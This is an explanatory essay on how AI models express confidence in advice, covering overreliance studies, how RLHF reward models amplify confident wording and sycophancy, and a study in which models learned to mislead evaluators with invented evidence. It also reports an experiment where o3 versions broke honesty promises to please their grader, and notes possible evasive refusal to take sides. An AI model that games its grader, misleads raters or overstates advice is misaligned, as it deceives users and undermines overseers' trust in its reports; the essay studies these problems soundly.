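The same habits affect how people use AI. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models from 2024 to answer multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with a phrase expressing confidence in each answer. When GPT-4o expressed near-absolute certainty, it was wrong 15% of the time, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The two Llama 3.1 models were wrong in 39% and 49% of such answers.

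The researchers then gave bilingual people hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied heavily on confident answers in every language. In Japanese, where the models hedged most, people were more likely to ignore the hedge than in English, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging. A phrase like "I think" can therefore convey different amounts of doubt in different languages. Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people rely even more on a plain answer than on one that stresses its certainty, so an assistant that says only "Go with A" may give a stronger impression than one that adds "I'm confident".

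Well-placed hedges can help people reject bad answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person described a piece, and an AI used the description to choose and place one. In most versions of the experiment, participants could not see which piece the AI had chosen and had to judge the choice from its message. The AI was right in about 36% of these moves.

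| AI's message | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 79% |
| With an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Describing the chosen piece helped a lot, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. In the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. On those moves, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. A real assistant does not know the correct answers, so this result is closer to an upper limit than to what developers could achieve today.

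The fourth version was more realistic. The researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge when the probability was spread over many pieces. This was a poor guide to the model's mistakes, because 13 of the 42 hedged moves were correct. On those 13, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, and people's average estimate of the chance that the move was right fell from 82% to 59%. On the wrong moves that received a hedge, acceptance fell only from 57% to 41%, which could be chance. The drop on correct moves is also only suggestive, because it rests on few moves and the researchers did not test it separately.

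An assistant that hedges everything is likely to have a similar problem, because users cannot tell which of its doubts matter. When it advises on small edges, it should hedge on the close decisions, including those that later turn out well. Telling the packaging firm that a purchase is a close call is useful only if the assistant does not say so about every purchase.

### Can exaggeration help the user?

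Overstating might sometimes benefit the person being advised. If the packaging firm would ignore an honest 55% and toss a coin, an adviser who says "80%" could make it better off by getting it to choose A.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found such an effect in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two cities a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw an AI's advice on the same scale, and could then change their response. The advice presented as the AI's was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. In an initial round, people changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much, then used it to calculate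 how much exaggeration should make people's final answers most accurate.

They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

> displayed log-odds = α × honest log-odds + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the adviser's actual confidence. Raising β to 1 turns 90% into 96%, but 55% into 77%. The best-performing version had a large β, because people tended to ignore advice given with only mild confidence. The method therefore exaggerates small edges the most.

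The researchers then randomly assigned 50 new participants per task to see either the honest or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice improved final accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task, according to the university's summary of the study, *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2022). Participants in Britain showed a similar benefit on the two tasks they tried.

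The benefit depends on the AI being right more often than the user. The advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%, and the gains were larger on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. In simulations, the gain shrank from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. The researchers also report that exaggeration raised people's confidence in correct answers, but this is weaker evidence because their measure adds a person's confidence when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. It therefore rewards higher confidence whenever people are right more than half the time, much as the plain-distance penalty favours claiming certainty.

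*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result from a similar task. The researchers asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time and whose average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. Calibrated advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. Overconfident advice raised it by only 7.2 points, because people followed more of the AI's wrong answers, and underconfident advice raised it by 6.5. People alone were right about 65% of the time, so this AI had a much smaller advantage over them than the Stanford advice had on its most successful tasks. That probably explains part of the difference in results, although the experiments also differed in how they altered the AI's confidence.

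Both experiments scored people mainly on whether they chose the right answer. In real decisions, people also use the probability to decide how much to stake or whether to investigate further. If the packaging firm believes "80%" instead of 55%, the most it will pay for a conclusive trial order falls from $45,000 to $20,000, because it sees only a 20% chance of losing $100,000. An exaggeration that stops the firm from tossing a coin could also stop it from buying a $30,000 trial that is well worth the money, or lead it to sign the three-year contract.

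### What exaggeration costs once users know

An exaggeration only works while people take it at face value. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw only an AI's stated confidence and judged whether its answer was right, then saw the correct answer after each of 50 rounds. People with an overconfident AI learned to discount its claims, improving from 55% accuracy to 87%, as good as people with a better-calibrated one. The experiment made this easy, because someone who knew the AI's pattern could have judged correctly 97% of the time. Users get far less feedback on advice to take slightly favourable actions, and that feedback is noisier, so an exaggeration could keep working on them for much longer.

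Telling users about the exaggeration can have drawbacks too. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with another 126 people, who learned at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and received feedback during ten practice questions. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, compared with 26% in the first experiment. They followed fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, hardly more than without the warning, while people who knew that their AI was well calibrated gained 12.5 points.

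People lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, instead of just correcting for the inflated numbers. The wording of the warning may have contributed, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the one people faced. The experiment also combined the warning with feedback, so we cannot tell which of them reduced trust.

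Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how users adapt over time. They accept that their method can mislead people and say it is not suitable for practical use. Their result still points to a real problem: people underuse good advice when it comes with a moderate probability. But their participants saw only a marker on a scale, which had to serve as both the recommendation and the probability. An adviser who writes in sentences can separate the two, saying "Choose A" as firmly as the decision requires while still reporting the probability as 55%. Neither Vodrahalli and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested whether this would stop people from ignoring a small edge.

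## How does training on human feedback reward persuasive justifications?

Training on human feedback rewards a persuasive justification if raters like it and can't check the advice it supports. The training also magnifies raters' preferences, so a slight preference for confident wording can become an assistant's usual style. Researchers have found that human raters, reward models and AI graders are biased against expressions of doubt, mostly on questions with known answers. It is reasonable to infer that the same training leads assistants to overstate the case for their advice on close calls, but the evidence for that is indirect.

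### From a rater's choice to a reward

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the packaging firm's question. Both recommend supplier A for the same reasons, but one calls A "clearly better" and the other calls it "slightly better". The rater can judge the argument and the tone but cannot see next year's invoices.

Developers commonly turn such choices into a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other:

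> P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Here x is the question, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to question x, and P is the probability that a rater prefers y₁. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Solving for the gap between the rewards gives ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers y₁.

If raters prefer "clearly better" to "slightly better" 62% of the time, a reward model that learns this preference will score "clearly better" about 0.49 higher (ln(0.62 / 0.38)) on similar questions, whether or not the evidence supports "clearly".

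### How a mild taste becomes a strong habit

Developers then adjust the assistant. In the standard version, they look for the answer probabilities π that maximise

> average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y to question x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible π is

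> π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution π*. A little algebra turns the quantity to be maximised into β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

For a choice between two wordings, Z cancels out, and training multiplies the odds of using one rather than the other by exp(gap / β). Suppose the starting model writes "clearly better" 40% of the time, or odds of 2 to 3, and β is 0.2. The multiplier is exp(0.49 / 0.2), or about 11.6. The odds rise to 7.7 to 1, so the trained assistant writes "clearly better" about 89% of the time.

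The other entries in this table start from the same 40%:

| Raters who prefer "clearly better" | Share after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 42% | 44% | 50% | 60% |
| 55% | 45% | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| 62% | 52% | 64% | 89% | 99% |

Raters preferred "slightly better" in 38% of comparisons, but the trained assistant uses it in only 11% of its answers. "Clearly better" always gets the higher reward, so the assistant gains by using it nearly every time, and only the penalty for drifting limits this. In the example, raising the share of answers that use "clearly better" from 40% to 89% increases the average reward by 0.24 and incurs a penalty of 0.10. Dividing the reward gap between the two phrases by 0.2 has the same effect as raising the raters' odds, 1.63 to 1, to the fifth power.

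The 62% and the 0.2 are illustrative, and the formula describes the result of perfect training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to study why assistants agree with users' mistakes. They define β as the reciprocal of the one used here, so their β of 5 is 0.2 here. They point out that, in practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and training only approximates the formula's solution. Either could change the size of the effect.

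### Why small edges are the most exposed

A given reward gap changes an assistant's behaviour most when the starting model is split between two wordings. With the same gap of 0.49 and β of 0.2, a model that already writes "clearly better" 95% of the time rises to more than 99%, and one that writes it 1% of the time rises to 10%. The model that starts at 40% rises to 89%. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to p(1 − p) times a term that depends on the rewards, where p is the starting share. A model seems most likely to vary between "clearly" and "slightly" when the evidence is close.

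Raters also have less reason to object when an answer overstates a small advantage than when it recommends the wrong option. If supplier A were plainly worse, many raters would notice, and an answer calling it "clearly better" would lose more comparisons than it could win by sounding confident. When A is slightly better, the overstated and accurate answers both recommend the right supplier, and a rater with only a few minutes can hardly tell a 55% case from an 80% one. Nothing then offsets the raters' preference for confident wording.

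Waiting for the invoices would not fix this if the rater still had to pick the answer closer to the result, because "80%" would be closer than "55%" in 55% of cases. The resulting reward gap of 0.20 in favour of "80%" is enough to raise that answer's share from 40% to 65% at β = 0.2.

Occasional objections from raters may not help much either. Suppose 40% of the starting model's answers overstate the case for A. Nine in ten of these are subtle, and raters prefer them to an honest answer 55% of the time. The rest are so blatant that raters prefer the honest answer 95% of the time. On average, the overstated answers have a lower reward than the honest ones, so very light training would slightly reduce overstating. But with β at 0.2, the blatant answers almost disappear and the subtle ones become more common, so the share of overstated answers rises from 40% to 62%. Developers who spot-checked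 the trained model's answers would find fewer blatant overstatements and might conclude that the training had worked.

### What raters and reward models prefer

All this depends on whether raters favour confident wording. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. When the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves, they found that crowdworkers had missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Crowdworkers also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than answers written without any instruction about tone. The researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

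Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were also correlated (0.68), although this may be because good answers sound more assertive. The experiment probably exaggerates the penalty for honest uncertainty, because the cautious models had instructions to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. That makes them sound like the unsure advisers whom listeners marked down in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, not like an adviser who confidently reports a 55% chance.

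Raters seem to dislike expressions of doubt more than they like expressions of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the human comparisons behind a public reward model. Hedges, such as "I think", appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of roughly 54.5 to 45.5, then with β at 0.2, training would raise the share of plain answers from 40% to 62%. This shift is smaller than in the worked example, but large for such a weak preference.

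The reward model showed a much stronger bias. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time, far more often than they did. The test may overstate the gap, because the researchers scored opening phrases such as "I think it's" without an answer attached. Still, a reward model can evidently learn a stronger bias than that of the raters whose judgments it is trained on, and training would then magnify that bias too.

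The same work compared three versions of GPT-3. The version trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges, while the two earlier versions did the opposite.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to numerical confidence. They attached random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to identical answers. Reward models clearly favoured the high scores, even for answers that raters had originally rejected. When the researchers gave low scores to the better answers and high scores to the worse ones, the reward models often picked the worse answer.

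They also compared models before and after training on human preferences. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the models gave a range of confidence scores before this training and mostly gave scores near the top of the scale after it. In the researchers' training runs, standard RLHF generally improved accuracy but made stated confidence a worse predictor of whether an answer was correct. Changing the reward reduced the problem, which supports their view that the reward was a cause. However, ordinary comparison data rarely include confidence scores, so the reward models were scoring a format that was rare in their training data.

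These results come from older models, but the bias persists. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. It compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge. Adding the hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average. A correction inside the reward models reduced the bias, so it does not seem to be an unavoidable side effect of recognising good answers.

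Fein and colleagues assume that a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one. That is sensible when the reward model can identify the correct answer, but not when one action is only slightly better, because "A is better" then leaves out something the firm needs to know. Their test shows that reward models penalise both unnecessary doubt and useful doubt about wrong answers, but it does not include cases where doubt is part of the correct answer.

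Reward models have other biases that could work against honest advice. Fein and colleagues found that several recent models, whose developers had tried to stop them from favouring long answers, now favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones. This could count against an honest account of a close call, which usually needs an extra sentence or two. Reward models also tend to favour agreement with the user, which matters if the firm has hinted that it likes A. When a user suggested a wrong answer, reward models favoured the wrong answer on about 24% to 63% of the questions they would otherwise have got right, depending on the model.

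Shapira and colleagues used this habit to test the magnifying step. For each question on which a user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and less common on the others. This is good evidence that optimisation magnifies a bias in the reward in either direction, though the bias tested here concerned agreement rather than confidence.

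The evidence on wording suggests that an assistant is more likely to learn "Go with A" than "A is clearly better". Raters and reward models score hedged statements lowest, but they score plain statements above those with boosters such as "clearly". People tend to take a plain answer as a confident one, so the trained assistant can still overstate a small advantage by leaving out the words that mark it as small.

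### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

An assistant can also win approval by arguing better for its conclusion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on public votes on chatbots' answers, and another used one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, gave them the story and three minutes per question, and paid them more for correct judgements. Another experiment used programming problems and rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

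| Set-up | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from public votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward from simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers hardly any more correct. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, so they were not being lazy. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. It also quoted selectively from the story and kept its argument consistent, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

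Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found from the experiment's code that the reward models never saw the stories, so the models could not check whether an argument was true. During training, the assistant saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. With no way to learn to answer correctly, the assistant could learn little besides how to sound convincing.

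Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with public votes, supplying the full stories and using a newer model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They tested only this version and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they have not shown that people would notice the corrected model's remaining mistakes. But their result is a good reason not to treat Wen and colleagues' figures as typical of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

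The flaw Chandna and colleagues found, that the stories were cut short, is relevant to actions with a small edge, where the missing information may be something like next year's invoices, which no developer can supply. When neither the rater nor the assistant can find out which answer is right, training has less opportunity to reward accuracy, and persuasive writing may account for more of the difference between answers. The analogy is only partial. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, its accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing information may increase the reward for persuasion without being enough to produce it.

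### Pleasing the grader

In these examples, an assistant picks up confident phrasing because it happened to earn a reward. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader likes and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

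They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these are swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A copy that followed only the leadership's wishes should keep the promise if it had learned that the leadership prefers honesty.

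The copies followed the grader instead. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader during training. In tests of coding style, later versions also sided with the grader over users or developers more often.

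An assistant with this tendency might report a 55% chance as 55% when it believes its grader checks calibration, but omit the uncertainty when it believes its grader likes decisive advice. This would be difficult to test, because the assistant would tend to give each tester the kind of advice the tester seemed to want. However, the experiment did not involve advice, and its training aimed to improve capabilities rather than to win human approval. Højmark and colleagues say their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested.

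### Persuading without boasting

Current assistants can make a weak case persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses for success.

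The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the volume of information it gives. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt that their partner had made things up (0.05).

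AI used fewer boosters and fewer hedges than the human persuaders did. This fits the evidence that raters favoured plain statements over both. It also means that removing words like "clearly" would not be enough to prevent overstating. An assistant could list eight true points in favour of supplier A, mention late deliveries in passing, and leave the firm thinking the decision is easy. Raters who reward thorough answers might well prefer this to a short reply in which the assistant says the choice is close.

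The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so their results show that it can change opinions, but not whether it does so when someone asks for neutral advice. They also don't show that RLHF produced this ability. The effect on opinion faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but it could still influence a decision made soon after the conversation, such as a firm signing a contract the same afternoon.

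### How far the evidence reaches on close calls

Most of these experiments used questions with a right answer, where overconfidence is easier to measure than on close calls. The claim that RLHF inflates advice on close calls therefore combines several findings: raters and reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, optimisation amplifies what the reward favours, and raters cannot easily check advice on a close call. Each finding has some support, but these experiments did not measure how training changed an assistant's advice on decisions where one option was known to be slightly better.

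Raters' preferences could also make an assistant more cautious. If a developer taught its raters to look for unsupported confidence, and 62% of them came to prefer "slightly better", the same formula with β at 0.2 would reduce "clearly better" from 40% of answers to about 5%. A preference for caution can just as easily become a habit of evasion. That might be why two of the models in Pradhan and colleagues' experiment so rarely reached a verdict on public policy, although explicit instructions from developers could also explain it. If raters want different things on different topics, an assistant could learn both to overstate the case for a supplier and to refuse to take sides on a tax.

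### Do AI graders and rubrics share the bias?

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge answers, because human raters are slow and expensive. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as judges by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing whether they were correct. The judges tended to mark answers down for these phrases. They also marked down expressions of certainty, though less. *Relying on the Unreliable* found the same order in its reward model, which scored plain statements highest, then expressions of certainty, then expressions of uncertainty.

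The effect varied greatly between models. Llama 3 8B, a small model, recognised 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 48% when they contained a hedge. For the larger Llama 3 70B, recognition fell only from 95% to 92%. Both models are old, and the trend suggests that today's much stronger judges may handle simple hedges better. However, Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models still had the problem, so this improvement shouldn't be assumed.

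Human judges in the same study did not share the bias and judged answers by whether they were correct. This seems to conflict with the evidence on human raters, but the tasks were different. Many of the questions came with a reference answer, so a judge only had to compare the given answer with it, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to find factual errors themselves. The bias may matter mainly when answers are hard to check, as with advice on close calls.

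A rubric, a list of points that an answer should contain, gives a developer more control over what the grader rewards. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) specify 7 to 20 items per question. Essential facts have a weight of 5, important reasoning 3 or 4, and optional style points 1 or 2, while common mistakes have a penalty of 1 or 2. In such a rubric for the packaging firm, recommending A might earn 5 points. If nobody wrote an item about the size of the advantage, the overstated and honest answers could score the same. Even if someone listed "presents the saving as certain" as a mistake, the overstated answer would lose at most 2 points.

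Some designers deliberately remove credit for expressing uncertainty. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and refines rubrics automatically, flags items that a weak, evasive answer could pass, such as those that reward saying "I don't know" instead of making reasonable assumptions and producing a usable analysis. This is a fair way to discourage evasion, but one of its examples of an item to replace is "Labels any assumed values as assumptions". The suggested replacement requires only that the answer state the assumed value and apply it consistently. If the packaging adviser guesses that a late delivery costs $2,000, and A's advantage depends on that figure, the firm needs to know it is a guess.

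Other rubrics reward non-committal answers by accident. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of how well models can be personalised to individual users, reviewed its own scoring and found that the rubric had counted replies such as "Are you asking about X or Y?" as engaged answers, although they did not answer the question. Longer replies also scored higher when the model had no information about the user (a correlation of 0.60), and the AI judges differed in how strictly they treated refusals. Under such a rubric, an assistant could earn credit by asking the packaging firm whether it cares more about price or reliability. This is a good question if the answer would change the recommendation, but the assistant could earn the same credit for using it to evade the firm's question when it would recommend A either way.

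## Do language models become more confident by explaining their choices?

It is not yet clear whether explaining a choice makes a language model more confident in it. Models do become more confident in an answer that appears to be their own, but this happens without their explaining it. Asking a model for reasons before it chooses can change its choice, and models judge whether their answers are correct slightly more accurately after working them out than before. Researchers have mostly not tested the closest equivalent of human bolstering, in which a model would choose supplier A, write a justification for the client, and then give A a higher probability than it would have without writing the justification.

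Training on human approval can reward persuasion and so teach an assistant to sound confident in every conversation. Bolstering, in which a model becomes more confident in a choice by explaining it, would be a separate problem because it would arise within a single conversation, from what the model had just written.

### Reasoning, justifying and stating confidence

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model compares the suppliers before choosing, the comparison can change its choice. If it chooses A and then explains why, the explanation comes too late to change the choice but can still affect a probability that the model states afterwards. A model can also state its confidence when the text contains no explanation, and several of the experiments measured only this kind of confidence.

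Many current assistants reason privately before they answer, so a reply that opens with reasons and ends with "so I recommend A" may be justifying a choice the model has already made.

### Sticking with an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked language models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They calculated each model's confidence in its answer from the probabilities it gave to the two options. Then they asked again, adding advice that supposedly came from another model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and the prompt stated the other model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the others the researchers replaced it with "xx". They could not have hidden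 the first answer from people in this way, because people would remember it.

Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when that answer was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city it was asked about. The model was not simply copying, because in an easier task it usually corrected the mistake when the researchers replaced its first answer with a wrong one. The effect of seeing the answer disappeared when they told the model that the answer came from a different model.

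The same models overreacted to disagreement. An ideal Bayesian would start from the model's initial confidence and adjust it according to the stated accuracy of the advice. By that standard, when the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved GPT-4o's confidence 2.44 times as far as it should have, and Gemma's 2.58 times. Agreeing advice moved both models' confidence about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

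A model can both stick to its answer and overreact to criticism because the two effects have different triggers, and they push its confidence in opposite directions. This table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian's, in percentage points:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
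| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

When the advice disagreed with Gemma's answer, Gemma overreacted, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence by more than the overreaction lowered it. GPT-4o got a smaller boost, and its confidence was still 25 points too low when it could see its answer. An assistant can therefore seem stubborn or easily swayed, depending on the model and on whether anyone has objected.

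Overreacting to disagreement could be especially harmful when an assistant only slightly favours one option, because a single objection could lead it to overstate the case for the other. Suppose an assistant gives supplier A a 55% chance of being cheaper, then learns that another adviser, who is right 70% of the time, prefers B. A Bayesian would lower A's chance to 34% and recommend B with 66% confidence. If the assistant moved 2.44 times as far, it would lower A's chance to about 5% and recommend B with 95% confidence. This is only an illustration, because the 2.44 ratio is an average.

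Opposing advice affected Gemma's answers even when it was no more accurate than a coin toss and a Bayesian would have ignored it. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched more often than not after such advice if its initial confidence was below about 77%.

### The answer only has to look like the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models favour an answer that appears in their own reply even if they did not choose it. The researchers placed each of the four options of a multiple-choice question in turn either in the model's reply or in the user's message, then asked how likely that option was to be correct. Six open-weight models were more confident in the same option when it appeared in their own reply, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers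 asked. The gap varied widely between models. With confidence stated as a percentage, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The result suggests that the packaging firm could take a simple precaution by pasting the assistant's advice into a new conversation as someone else's proposal and asking for the probability there. In the experiment, overconfidence fell and calibration improved when answers were presented as the user's. With real advice, though, the assistant might agree too readily if the firm seemed to like the proposal.

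Other work suggests that a sense of control affects how models judge their choices, as it does for people. Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that models favoured options they had chosen, especially when the set-up implied that they were in control. The bias may be weaker in larger models. PsyPost's *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* describes a related test of whether consistency and perceived choice affected GPT-4o.

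These effects resemble the way people defend a position they have already taken, but Kumaran and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not ask the models to justify their choices. They also tested models already trained to act as assistants, so that training may have caused the effects. Kumaran and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment on models trained without RLHF.

### Reasons before and after a choice

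The best evidence on the timing of reasons comes from *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could stand in for residents in housing surveys. The researchers gave each model a political party and a housing situation, such as renting, and asked how strongly it would support affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. In one part of the study, three models answered the same questions by choosing only, by choosing and then explaining briefly, or by explaining and then choosing.

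| Model | Answers that changed when reasons came first | Answers that changed when reasons came after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 1.4% |

Both columns compare the answers with those from the choice-only version. Reasons written after a choice cannot change it, so the second column roughly shows how much answers vary because of other factors. One is chance, because the researchers let the models' answers vary randomly between runs. Another is that the request to explain may affect the choice before the model writes any reasons, much as accountability affects people who know in advance that they will have to justify themselves. Giving reasons first clearly made a difference for Qwen and Gemma, but much of the change for Phi-4 may have had other causes.

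Giving reasons first lowered Gemma's average support by 0.36 points on a four-point scale and Qwen's by 0.16, while Phi-4's increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. The reasons may have drawn attention to certain facts, since all three models mentioned distance more often when they explained first, by 14 to 34 percentage points.

Asking for reasons could similarly change which of two suppliers an assistant chooses if it focused on whatever was easiest to write about, such as price. However, a change in this study could be as small as one step on the scale. There was also no correct answer, so the results cannot show whether the reasons made the choices better or worse. Cai and colleagues did not measure confidence either.

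### Confidence before and after working out an answer

Working through a question can make a model's confidence more realistic. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the probability that they would answer a question correctly. The models then answered it and gave the probability that their answer was right. On factual, logical and mathematical questions, the second estimate was better calibrated in nearly every setting and usually better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gains were generally modest and largest in mathematics.

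This is consistent with models becoming more confident after seeing their own answers. A model can learn how hard a problem is by solving it and still be overconfident in its answer. Kale's result is less reassuring for close calls, where most of the uncertainty is about the future. Working through an equation may expose an error, but writing out the case for A can't show whether deliveries will be late next year.

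In an earlier study, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four language models to predict American football results and Academy Award winners, answer trivia questions, and play a drawing game similar to Pictionary. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It*, the models, unlike the people, failed to adjust their confidence after performing poorly. These models were older than most of those Kale tested, so newer ones may do better.

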